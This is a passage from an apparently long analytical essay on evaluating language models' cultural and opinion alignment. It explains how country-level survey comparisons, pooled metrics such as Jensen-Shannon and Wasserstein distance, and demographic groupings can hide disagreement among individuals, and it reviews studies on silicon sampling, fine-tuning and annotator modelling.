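| Rule orientation / employment stability | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Rule orientation / stress | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Employment stability / stress | −0.11 | 0.44 |

Among countries, every pair of measures is clearly correlated. Among individuals, the correlations are close to zero, and two have the opposite sign. A country can therefore score high on uncertainty avoidance, but there is hardly any corresponding trait in individuals. An employee's stress, for example, is almost no help in predicting whether that employee likes rules. Minkov and Hofstede themselves wrote that the dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", but Brewer and Venaik found articles in five leading business journals that used them this way. One argued from Japan's national score that Japanese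 people are more open to instructions from superiors than Americans are.

The same mismatch appears outside Hofstede's questions, which came from a staff survey at IBM. *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* used ten measures of whether people see themselves as independent or as embedded in relations with others. The measures distinguished cultures and social classes, but their correlations with one another among individuals were negligible.

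Other questionnaires show a closer match between societies and individuals. In GLOBE, a later study of middle managers in many countries, four questions about uncertainty avoidance had loadings (correlations with the dimension they are meant to measure) of 0.70 to 0.93 between societies and 0.37 to 0.58 within them. The loadings within societies suggest that a weaker version of the dimension also exists among individuals, although Brewer and Venaik cite these results as evidence that it exists only for societies.

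The best evidence that values are structured similarly across individuals and across countries comes from *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues, 2010). The researchers used data from Schwartz's values questionnaire in 53 and 66 countries. They drew one map for individuals and another for country averages, placing values that go together close to each other, then rotated and scaled the maps to fit as closely as possible. The two structures were substantially similar. Some of the remaining difference came from the small number of countries, which makes the national map less certain, and some came from particular questions that changed position between the maps.

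Whether national dimensions also describe individuals depends on the questionnaire, so researchers have to test it each time. Hofstede's latest questionnaire performs poorly even when used to compare countries. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested three of its six scales on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They used Cronbach's alpha, which should be at least 0.70, to measure how well the questions on each scale go together across countries. Alpha was 0.31 for indulgence, 0.04 for individualism and −0.71 for power distance.

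This makes a language model's score on such a dimension hard to interpret. *The American Ghost in the Machine* followed Hofstede's recommendation of at least 50 responses, but 50 responses from one model may be more like one person answering repeatedly than a sample of 50 people. Hofstede's formulas are meant for population averages, and nothing in the evidence above suggests they work for a single respondent.

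### Can a model match countries but not people?

A language model's predictions can also be accurate for groups but useless for individuals. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, tested this with "silicon sampling", in which a language model answers a survey in place of real respondents. Wang took 685 people from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, described each person to a model using 20 facts such as age, education and political orientation, and asked it 42 questions from the survey. Wang used two small open models from 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

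Wang then compared the models' answers with the real ones, for country averages and for individuals. With the better model, Qwen, the simulated and real country averages on a typical question correlated at 0.44. Within a country, the correlation between a person's real answer and the simulated one was typically 0.03 or less. A simple regression on five demographic traits reached a correlation of 0.21, so the descriptions contained useful information that the model did not use.

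Most of the accuracy of Qwen's country averages came from giving it the country's name. When Qwen received only a person's age and sex, its country averages had almost no correlation with the real ones (−0.03). Adding the country raised the correlation to 0.52, but further details brought no consistent improvement. Qwen seems to have applied a rough estimate for each country to everyone there.

Accurate simulated averages for a country also did not indicate accurate simulations of its individual people. Across the 42 questions, simulated and real averages correlated at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel, but the individual-level correlations were only 0.01 within Switzerland and 0.08 within Israel. Across all 30 countries, accuracy for averages and accuracy for individuals correlated at −0.21, with an uncertainty interval from −0.49 to 0.10. This is evidence against a strong positive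 relationship, but it does not establish a negative one.

Newer and larger models may predict individuals better. Part of the failure also came from the question format. When Wang labelled the ends of the answer scales in words, the typical individual correlation on 22 questions rose from 0.01 to 0.08. But a developer who wants to claim that a model predicts individuals has to test it on individuals, whatever its results for countries.

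### When does inference from groups to individuals work?

Political scientists often have to infer individual behaviour from group figures because ballots are secret, so they have worked out when this succeeds. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) starts from the 1968 US presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents, but a survey found that only 0.3% of Black voters in the former Confederate states had voted for him. His votes came from white people, who supported him more strongly where more Black people lived.

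In the example with three countries, each country's mean score must satisfy

country mean = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *N*,

where *p* is the religious share, *R* the average score of religious people and *N* that of everyone else. We know the mean and *p*, which leaves one equation with two unknowns for every country. The usual solution, called ecological regression, draws a straight line through the countries' means and extends it to 0% and 100% religious. Here it gives 0.80 for non-religious people and 0.40 for religious ones. The true averages, as we saw, are 0.61 and 0.59.

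Ecological regression gives the right answer on average if any variation in *R* and *N* between countries is unrelated to the religious share and to the size of the country. If religious people scored 0.70 and others 0.60 everywhere, the country means would be 0.62, 0.65 and 0.68, and the regression line would recover both scores exactly. Our example doesn't meet the condition, because *R* falls from 0.80 to 0.50 as the religious share rises.

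It is also enough to assume the weaker condition that *R* and *N* are unrelated to the religious share and to size among countries that are alike in other measured respects, such as income. The researcher then includes these other characteristics in the regression. But if a characteristic is closely tied to the religious share, including it leaves little variation in that share for estimating *R* and *N*. Kuriwaki and McCartan give the example of the proportion of a county's people who were enslaved in 1860. This proportion would help to explain white support for Wallace, but it tracks the Black share of the population so closely that including it would make the estimates very unstable.

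The group figures cannot show whether the condition holds. Suppose that in all three countries religious people scored 0.40 and others 0.80. The country means would again be 0.72, 0.60 and 0.48. The same figures are therefore consistent with a model that agrees more with religious people in every country and with one that agrees much less with them. The regression line passes through all three points in both cases, so a good fit is not evidence that the condition holds. Gnaldi, Tomaselli and Forcina (2015) make the general point in *Ecological fallacy and covariates* that the errors left over from such a regression are uncorrelated with the group shares whether or not the condition holds, so they cannot reveal a violation.

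Even without assumptions, a researcher can calculate limits on each group's average. If scores must lie between 0 and 1 and country A's mean is 0.72, the non-religious 80% must average between 0.65 and 0.90, while the religious 20% could have any average from 0 to 1. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) notes that such limits are often wide, and proposes narrowing them with assumptions about the direction of a relationship but not its size. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) recommends that researchers routinely test how much their estimates would change if their assumptions were somewhat wrong.

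Researchers have also tested the methods on data where they know the individual answers. Kuriwaki and McCartan found that every method they tried tended to exaggerate the political differences between racial groups and to underestimate how many voters split their ticket between parties. Gnaldi and colleagues had records of who voted in a 2012 primary election in Palermo, together with each person's age and sex. Three methods gave estimates far from the truth. Including the sizes of the age and sex groups should have corrected the bias, but it did not help because age and sex were only weakly related to voting. Demographic traits are often weak predictors of opinions too, so surveys are likely to have similar problems.

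Researchers can usually avoid this problem with survey data, however, because the pollster recorded each person's religion and opinions together. Anyone with the respondent-level data from the World Values Survey can calculate *R* and *N* for each country directly. Users of GlobalOpinionQA would have to go back to the original surveys to do this.

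## How can a model score well on a group whose members disagree?

Group figures can mislead even for a single country, because a model can match the share of people who gave each answer without resembling anyone who lives there.

### Two camps, one distribution

Suppose half the people in a country answer "yes" to a question and the other half answer "no". A model that gives each answer half the time matches the country exactly, so its Jensen-Shannon similarity to the country is 1. But its similarity to either half alone is only 0.44.

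In another imaginary country, nobody has made up their mind. Each resident leans equally towards both answers and picks one when the interviewer asks. A survey would again find 50% "yes" and 50% "no", and the model would again score 1. Here the score describes the residents well, because each of them answers as the model does.

The divided country and the undecided one have the same survey percentages. A pollster could tell them apart by interviewing the same people again a week later. Everyone in the divided country would repeat their answer, while about half the people in the undecided country would change theirs. GlobalOpinionQA keeps only percentages, so its users cannot make this check.

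The mismatch can be worse when researchers ask a model to answer as members of particular subgroups. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a population with two equally large subgroups, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. The model reverses these shares, giving 20% for the first subgroup and 80% for the second. Across the whole population, both the people and the model choose A half the time. The total variation distance between their answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer shares, is therefore 0 for the population but 0.6 for each subgroup. Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed in a real model.

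### Why pooling usually flatters a model

A country's answer shares form a pooled distribution, which is the average of its subgroups' distributions weighted by their size. If a subgroup makes up a share *w* of the country, and a share *p* of its members choose some answer, the country's share for that answer is the sum of *w* × *p* over all subgroups.

For several common distances, pooling can never make a model look worse:

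distance to the pooled distribution ≤ weighted average of the distances to the subgroups.

The proof is shortest for total variation. Suppose the model gives an answer with probability *m*. The weights add up to 1, so the difference between *m* and the pooled share is the weighted average of the differences between *m* and each subgroup's share. Positive and negative differences cancel at least partly, so the size of the pooled difference is at most the weighted average of the sizes of the subgroup differences. Summing over all the answers and halving gives the inequality.

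The same argument works for the Wasserstein distance on an ordered scale. One can calculate that distance by finding the share of each distribution that lies below each gap between neighbouring answers, then adding up the differences. The pooled share below a gap is again a weighted average of the subgroups' shares, so the differences can cancel in the same way.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, the quantity before the square root, needs a little calculus. An answer with shares *p* and *m* contributes

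½ [ *p* log *p* + *m* log *m* − (*p* + *m*) log((*p* + *m*)/2) ].

With *m* fixed and natural logarithms, the second derivative with respect to *p* is *m* ÷ (2*p*(*p* + *m*)), which is never negative. The contribution is therefore a convex function of *p*, so its value at an average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. Adding over the answers again gives the inequality.

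The inequality holds however finely we divide the group, even if we treat each person as a subgroup of one, with 100% on the answer that person chose. OpinionQA uses the Wasserstein distance, so a model's score for a group is at least as high as the average score the same answers would get if compared with each member separately.

A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. A model that is far from a group on one of these distances must be at least as far from some part of the group, but a model that is close to the group may still be far from every part of it.

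Pooling improves a model's score only to the extent that its errors on the different camps cancel. In the divided country, the model that answers 50/50 has a total variation distance of 0.5 from each camp but 0 from the country as a whole. A model that always answers "yes" has a distance of 0 from one camp and 1 from the other, which averages 0.5. Its distance from the country is also 0.5, so pooling does not improve its score.

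### GlobalOpinionQA's square root

Durmus and colleagues scored countries with the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the guarantee fails for this measure. In the divided country, the model that always answers "yes" has a distance of 0 from the "yes" camp and 1 from the "no" camp, an average of 0.5. Its distance from the country as a whole is 0.558, so pooling the two camps makes the model look worse.

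This happens because taking a square root enlarges small divergences more than large ones. The model's divergence from the country is 0.311, well below the camps' average of 0.5. The square root raises 0.311 to 0.558 but leaves the camps' divergences at 0 and 1, so their average is still 0.5.

The effect can be larger when one camp is small. If 90% of people answer "yes", the model that always answers "yes" is 0.23 from the country, so it scores 0.77. Its distance from each resident's camp, averaged over all residents, is 0.10, so its average score is 0.90.

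The inequality still holds for the squared distances, so a model can't be further from a country than it is from the country's subgroup furthest from the model. But a GlobalOpinionQA country score can be higher or lower than the average score for the country's subgroups, and we can't tell which without data on those subgroups.

### Random answers

A model can score well on a group without any information about it if the group's answers are evenly spread. On Pew's question about military force, a model that picked one of the four answers at random would have a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.82 to Turkey, where answers were fairly spread out. The same model would score 0.47 for a country where 85% of people chose one answer and 5% chose each of the others. The whole difference comes from how much the people in each country agree, so the higher score doesn't show that the model represents Turkish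 opinion better.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, found a similar effect in real comparisons. They gave 43 language models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and compared the models' token probabilities with the answers of about 3.2 million people. The questions were mostly factual, such as whether the person has health insurance or has given birth in the past 12 months.

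The models strongly tended to choose whichever answer was labeled A. To remove the effect of labels and positions, the researchers shuffled the options and averaged over the orders. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, then chose each option about equally often on every question. Models trained to follow instructions varied more from question to question, but each was still closer, on average, to a uniform distribution than to the census. GPT-4 came nearest to the human answers, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

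As a result, the models seemed most aligned with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants or Catholics, and that models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. The groups that seemed closest to the base models had the most even answers among the income, ideology and religion groups, while over-65s and widowed people had the least even answers among the age and marital-status groups. The base models may therefore have matched the spread of a group's answers without reflecting its opinions in particular.

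This explanation fits some models better than others. On the OpinionQA surveys, Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 Instruct models did not follow the pattern before the researchers averaged over the option orders. More recent models also answer much less randomly. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* asked ten models each question 20 times. On average, about one of Claude Opus 4.6's 20 answers differed from its most common answer, compared with two for GPT-5.5 and five for DeepSeek V4. Random answering probably explains little of the scores of models this consistent.

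### Midpoint answers

Some studies compare a model's answers with a group's average answer, which may be one that no member chose. If half of a group choose 1 on a five-point scale and half choose 5, the mean is 3, so a model that always answers 3 matches it perfectly.

The table compares four models with this group. The last column scores each model against one person at a time. The score is 1 minus one quarter of the average number of steps between the model's answers and the person's, since 4 steps is the largest possible difference.

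| Model's answers | Difference between means | Wasserstein score | Jensen-Shannon similarity | Average score against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Always 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

Comparing means does not distinguish the first three models. The model that always answers 3 scores poorly on Jensen-Shannon similarity, because nobody in the group gave that answer. Its Wasserstein score is the same as that of a model that sides entirely with one camp. All the models score equally against individuals, because every point on the scale is on average two steps from the group members' answers.

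The midpoint does better in a less polarised group. If people's answers are spread evenly over the five points, a model that always answers 3 is on average 1.2 steps from a person and scores 0.70 against individuals. A model that always answers 1 is on average 2 steps away and scores 0.50. The middle of the scale is therefore a fairly safe guess for a model with no information about the group.

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to answer Hofstede's questionnaire as an average person from each of 20 countries. On nearly every dimension, the models' results for all the countries clustered near the centre, although the real national scores differ far more. India had the smallest gap between the models' results and its real scores. The researchers attribute this to India's scores being close to the global average, not to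 the models being good at representing India.

To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues propose a "deviation ratio", which divides the distance between a country's real scores and the global average by the distance between the country's real scores and the models' results. The United States then has the highest ratio, at 1.99. India has 1.02, and Bangladesh has the lowest, at 0.59.

The ratio removes the advantage of countries with typical averages, but it favours unusual ones. If the models make equally large errors for two countries, and one is twice as far from the global average, its ratio is twice as high. The ratio also uses national averages throughout, so it treats a country where most people hold moderate views the same as one divided between the extremes.

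Scoring against individuals may also reward midpoint answers. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* scored each model against every respondent and averaged the scores. Its main text describes Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large as tending to answer at the midpoint, and these two models had the highest overall scores, 0.746 and 0.717. The other eight scored between 0.607 and 0.705. The appendix instead lists Claude Opus 4.6, which had the third-highest score, alongside Mistral Large. Respondents who gave more extreme answers clearly had lower alignment scores with those two models, as expected if the models favour the middle.

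Models that favour middle answers may also agree with Europeans on more of the content, so their high scores don't prove that the middle answers were the cause. The researchers also scored an artificial model that always answered in the exact centre of the scale. It matched some groups better than others, but these differences could not explain the main pattern in which groups the real models matched best. Midpoint answers might therefore raise a model's overall score without determining which groups it seems to favour.

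### Majority answers

If researchers score a model by how often it gives the same answer as an individual, it scores highest by always giving the majority answer. In a group where 60% answer "yes" and 40% answer "no", a model that always answers "yes" matches 60% of people. A model that reproduces the group's distribution answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, so it matches a randomly chosen person only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

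The same holds for any number of answers. A model's expected rate of agreement with a group is the average of the shares of the group that give each answer, weighted by how often the model gives that answer. A weighted average can't exceed the largest share, so the model does best by always giving the most common answer. On the military-force question, a model that always said "never" would agree with 39% of Turks, while one that gave each answer as often as Turks do would agree with 29% on average.

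A score that compares distributions reverses the ranking of the two models. In the 60/40 group, the model that matches the group's distribution has a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 1, and the model that always answers "yes" has 0.51.

Comparing only the model's top answer with the group's top answer discards even more. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this in one of its scores, which compares the model's most probable answer with each group's majority answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 51% then counts as fully agreeing with a group where 95% say "yes". The paper notes that this score can indicate strong alignment even when the model also gives other options high probabilities, and it adds a second score based on the full distributions.

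The way researchers question a model can also push its answers towards the majority. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared asking models for a single answer with asking them for a distribution of answers. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, the gap between the models' spread of answers and the human spread was 0.056 to 0.090 with single answers and 0.011 to 0.023 with distributions. On the World Values Survey, the gap was 0.23 to 0.38 with single answers and about 0.04 with distributions.

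### Two questions from GlobalOpinionQA

Durmus and colleagues asked a model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, and it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. But 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The researchers note that models trained with human feedback, as this one was, tend to spread their probability less evenly across answers than models trained only to predict text.

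If we treat the question as having only these two answers, the model's similarity is 0.55 to the United States, 0.49 to Turkey and 0.22 to Russia. This ranking fits the general finding that the model was closer to Americans than to Russians. But its similarity is 0.92 to the Americans who chose democracy and 0.03 to those who chose the economy. The gap of 0.89 between these two groups of Americans is far larger than the gap of 0.33 between the United States and Russia.

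The other question was whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. The possible answers were "acceptable", "unacceptable", "not a moral issue" and "depends on the situation". About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians said it was unacceptable. When the prompt didn't mention a country, the model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% and gave 67.3% to "depends on the situation".

Durmus and colleagues then asked the model how someone from Russia would answer. The probability of "morally unacceptable" rose to 73.9%, although Russians were divided and this was not their most common answer. "Morally acceptable" got only 0.5%, but 42.1% of Russians had chosen it. The model's written explanation was that most Russians would consider such sex unacceptable.

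The model's total variation distance from the Russian distribution was at least 0.43, whatever it did with the two remaining answers. Yet across the whole dataset, asking the model to answer as a Russian made its answers more similar to Russians' answers than to those of any other country. A country's average score can therefore improve even when the model's answers to particular questions are severely distorted.

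### What happens when developers train for alignment?

If some scores reward majority answers, training a model to score higher might make it ignore minorities. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tested this with six open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used 31 questions from the World Values Survey and 80 respondents from each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, China, Bolivia and the United States. They gave the model each respondent's country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and told it to answer from the perspective of a person with those characteristics.

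They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on the answers that 20 other respondents per country gave on the same topics. A second version left out the answers from the United States and Australia. The alignment score compared the model's answer with the real person's. A nearby answer earned partial credit on ordered questions, while the other questions required an exact match.

Zhang and colleagues also measured diversity as the average difference between a model's answers for people from different countries. They scored both alignment and diversity from 0 to 100.

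| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity between countries | 17.5 to 31.2 | 0.5 to 10.6 | 37.9 |
| Share choosing the most common human answer | 39% to 42% | 46% to 58% | 50% |
| Number of different answers used per question | 2.1 to 2.7 | 1.1 to 1.7 | 3.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the alignment scores by between 1.7 and 11.9 points but lowered diversity in every model. Google's Gemma 2 gained 2.2 points of alignment in the version without American and Australian examples, while its diversity fell from 17.5 to 0.5. It then gave almost the same answer to a question whichever country it was supposed to represent.

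Part of this trade-off follows from the measures themselves. Suppose 60% of people in every country answer "yes" to a question, and none of the personal details help predict who they are. Two people from different countries then disagree 48% of the time. A model that always answers "yes" gets an individual accuracy of 60% and a diversity of 0. A model that matches the distribution gets a diversity of 48, as people do, but an accuracy of only 52%. When personal details predict opinions poorly, even a model's best possible guesses at each person's answer will vary less than people's actual answers.

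This is stronger in Zhang and colleagues' experiment because they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer. A model that had correctly learned a 60/40 split between "yes" and "no" would answer "yes" every time. The experiment therefore shows that the models' answers became more uniform, but not that their underlying probabilities did. Reading the token probabilities, or sampling repeatedly at a nonzero temperature, would have shown whether the probabilities also changed.

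Still, a strategy of giving each country's most common answer can't explain all the results. A model using it would vary between countries on topics where national majorities differ, such as religion, but Gemma 2 hardly varied at all. On Zhang and colleagues' question about how often people attend religious services, 39% of people chose the most common answer, and most fine-tuned models moved towards it. But one version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6% of people had chosen.

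On a question about trusting people of another nationality, nearly all the fine-tuned models always answered "do not trust very much", while 53.8% of people answered "trust somewhat". Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models chose an answer close to most of the human answers. That can't have been the best way to raise their score, because when more than half of people choose one answer, always giving that answer minimises the average distance from them. The human figures may also come from few people, since the three reported shares, 53.8%, 26.9% and 15.4%, match 14, 7 and 4 people out of 26.

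The researchers also report that fine-tuning made the models worse for the Nigerian subgroup with the lowest alignment. The largest drop was in Qwen 2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. But the score fell for all six models only when the training data left out the United States and Australia. With the full training data, it fell for three models and rose for the other three. The evidence that fine-tuning harms this subgroup is therefore mixed, whereas every model lost diversity with both versions of the training data.

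### When is the group distribution the right target?

For some purposes, a model should match the group's distribution. Forecasting a referendum, for example, requires knowing the shares of "yes" and "no", but not which people hold which opinion. In the 60/40 group, the model that reproduces the split would forecast the result correctly, while the model that always answers "yes" would forecast a unanimous vote, even though it agrees with more individuals.

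Wu and Bodhwani use the term distributional pluralism for the aim of having a model give each answer as often as some population does. They distinguish this from covering the range of views people hold, and from answering faithfully as a particular group would. A high score on one of these aims doesn't show that a model meets the others, so researchers should say which aim they are testing and for which people.

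Durmus and colleagues can defend their method by pointing to its purpose, which was to measure whether models represent some perspectives too much or too little. They write that they were not prescribing how models should reflect human values. Comparing a model's answers with a country's distribution is enough to show that the model gives "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35% when 41% of Americans choose it, even without knowing who those Americans are.

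Even for a claim about a population, a small distance doesn't guarantee that the model includes every common opinion. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model that gives 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives an answer that 10% of the group chose. The Jensen-Shannon distance is larger, at 0.24, but it doesn't show that an answer is missing either. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking separately for missing answers and accounting for sampling error in the survey percentages.

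How the model expresses the distribution also matters. In the divided country, one model might tell everyone that opinion is split 50/50, and another might answer "yes" in half of its conversations and "no" in the other half. Both could get a perfect score, depending on how the researchers collect the answers. But the first model describes the country correctly to every user, while the second contradicts each user half the time and never mentions that people disagree.

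## Do narrower demographic groups remove the hidden disagreement?

Comparing the model with narrower groups than a whole country, such as German women over 60 with a university degree, can reveal only some of the hidden disagreement. It can show how older Germans differ from younger ones, or graduates from other people, but not how people who share all the listed traits differ from each other. Such people often disagree nearly as much as the country as a whole.

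In the ten-point example, two people from the same country differ by 2.8 points on average. If sex, age and education explain 10% of the variance within the country, two people of the same sex, age and education still differ by 2.7 points on average. These traits would have to explain 75% of the variance to halve the average difference.

The traits that surveys record usually explain far less. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Hu and Collier in which gender, age, education and similar traits explained less than 10% of the variance in how people judged texts on most of the subjective tasks. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) describes another study, in which agreement among people with identical basic demographics was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect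 agreement.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) compared people of the same sex, age group, education level and region in a Korean survey of 3,008 people. On three questions about environmental policy, respondents picked their first and second choices from eight or nine options. Two people with the same four traits picked the same pair of options 3.7% to 7.6% of the time, depending on the question, compared with about 3% to 4% if everyone had picked at random. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol answered the same questions using descriptions of invented Koreans, two personas with the same four traits picked the same pair 46% to 47% of the time.

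### Scoring 50,116 people one at a time

*People Are Not Just Their Countries*, a study from Ghent University, looks at countries and demographic groups together. It uses the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral 47 of the survey's questions about values and opinions, in English. They used the most common of each model's 20 answers to a question. The main analysis leaves out questions that at least one model never answered.

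For each person, model and question, the score is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ *R*,

where *R* is the number of possible answers. If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The average over all questions is the person's alignment score with that model, and a group's score is the average of its members' scores. Since every person has a score, the researchers could regroup the same people by country or by any of 15 social variables, including education, income, occupation and religion.

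The table gives some of the gaps between group scores, averaged over the ten models.

| Groups compared | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People who find it easiest and hardest to live on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

On a five-point scale, even the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a step per question. But the gaps form a clear pattern, with the models agreeing more with people who were richer, better educated or less religious. The researchers suggest that religious people's lower scores may reflect traditional views, since the survey includes questions about gender equality and gay and lesbian people. When they resampled the models' answers, the overall scores moved noticeably, but the gaps between groups stayed about the same.

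### Do countries differ because of who lives there?

Sweden and Bulgaria differ in education, income and religion, so the gap between their scores might come from the mix of people in each country. To test this, the Ghent researchers reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix, a technique called inverse propensity weighting. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a person lived in each country, based on 15 social variables. It picked the right country out of 30 for 35% of respondents. They divided each person's survey weight by the estimated probability for their actual country. This gives more weight to people who are unusual for their country but common in the whole sample.

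In the three imaginary countries from the discussion of the ecological fallacy, religious people make up 20% of country A, 50% of B and 80% of C. To reweight all three to a religious share of 50%, a researcher would count each religious person in A 2.5 times and each other person 0.625 times, and swap those weights in C. The country scores would change from 0.72, 0.60 and 0.48 to 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45. The gap between A and C would grow from 0.24 to 0.30, because the difference in religion had been hiding part of it. If that difference had been the only cause of the gap, reweighting would have removed it.

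Reweighting the real data reduced the standard deviation of the 30 country scores only slightly, by 1% (DeepSeek V4) to 15% (Mistral Large). For Claude Opus 4.6, which had the largest differences between countries, it fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The mix of people, as described by these 15 variables, therefore explains only a small part of the differences between countries.

The test works less well for religion. If a survey includes hardly any Orthodox Christians, for example, reweighting cannot reliably show how a country with many of them would score. Some imbalance in religious denomination remained after reweighting. The treatment of extreme weights also mattered for a few countries. Israel's score was about 0.02 below average before reweighting. It moved close to average when the researchers capped the largest weights, but stayed near its original level when they dropped the respondents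 with those weights. This choice hardly affected the overall spread between countries.

### What country and 15 traits leave unexplained

The Ghent researchers also tried to predict each person's alignment score, and tested the predictions on people they hadn't used to fit the statistical model. Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variance in scores, which was about as much as all 15 social variables together, or more. Country and social variables combined explained between 27.8% (for DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (for Claude Opus 4.7). This was clearly better than either alone, so neither countries nor demographic groups can replace the other.

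Even the best predictions left 57% to 72% of the variance unexplained. For Claude Opus 4.6, the study's figures imply that two random people from the same country differ in their alignment scores by roughly 0.06, which is more than the average gap between Protestants and Muslims. Errors in individual answers probably account for only part of this variation, because each score averages over more than 40 questions and random errors partly cancel.

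The study also gives reason to doubt that narrower combinations of traits would help much. It compared a simple regression, which adds up the effect of each trait, with a more flexible method that can detect effects specific to a combination, such as being young, rural and female. With only the social variables, the flexible method explained barely more for nine of the ten models. People with a particular combination of traits thus scored about what the separate effects of those traits would predict.

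Even a perfect prediction of alignment scores would not reveal every camp. If a model answers in the middle of a scale, people at opposite ends get the same score, and they could also share every demographic trait.

The results also depend on which questions are used. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 21 questions that describe imaginary people with different priorities, country explained much less for most models, both in absolute terms and compared with the social variables. Claude Opus 4.6 was the clear exception. The researchers suggest that questions on wider social and political issues may partly capture a country's political climate and media.

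Other studies find that the best way to group people varies with the topic. Using World Values Survey data, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that changing country alone shifted the distribution of answers by an average of 0.478 on a Jensen-Shannon measure, compared with 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. But *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) found that demographic traits explained more of the variation in attitudes to using chatbots for emotional support than country did. Among demographic groups in Singapore, *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) found the most disagreement on religious values and the least on social capital and trust.

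### Do demographic groups help to predict a person's answers?

If narrow groups captured most disagreement, knowing someone's group would help a lot in predicting their answers. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 111,780 judgments of whether online comments are toxic. The judgments came from 5,002 annotators, people who label texts for training and testing AI systems.

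Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's earlier judgments. They then added layers shared by everyone in the same group, for one trait at a time (gender, age, education or sexual orientation). As a control, they shuffled people into random groups of the same sizes. The table shows how well each version predicted individual judgments, on a scale up to 100 that gives toxic and non-toxic comments equal weight.

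| Annotators | No groups | Real gender groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |

Real demographic groups did not significantly improve the predictions for any of the four traits, and worked no better than random groups. But the model had already learned from about 17 earlier judgments by each person, so the experiment shows only that demographic groups added little to a person's own record. They might still help predict the judgments of someone who has no record.

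Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested this in *Beyond Demographics*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on judgments by 2,614 people in five tasks, such as rating how offensive or polite a text is. Some versions also included each person's age, gender, race and education as input. When the training data included other judgments by the same people, these traits improved the predictions, but an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. For people who were not in the training data, the traits made almost no difference.

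In this experiment, the gains from demographic traits came mainly from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared, so each was a group of one. Their combination worked like an ID number, because it let the model identify a person it already had data on.

Both experiments used small models and only annotators from the United States, and other researchers have found different results. *Beyond Demographics* discusses a study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits improved the predictions and ID numbers made them worse. Traits may also help more when the texts are about the annotators' own groups. For example, LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than other people do.

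Checking a model's accuracy separately for each demographic group can also miss that the model does worse where people disagree. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that models imitating survey respondents were about equally accurate across genders, age groups and household types. The models were less accurate on questions that divided people and for people whose answers were uncommon.

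### Two methods that gain from demographic structure

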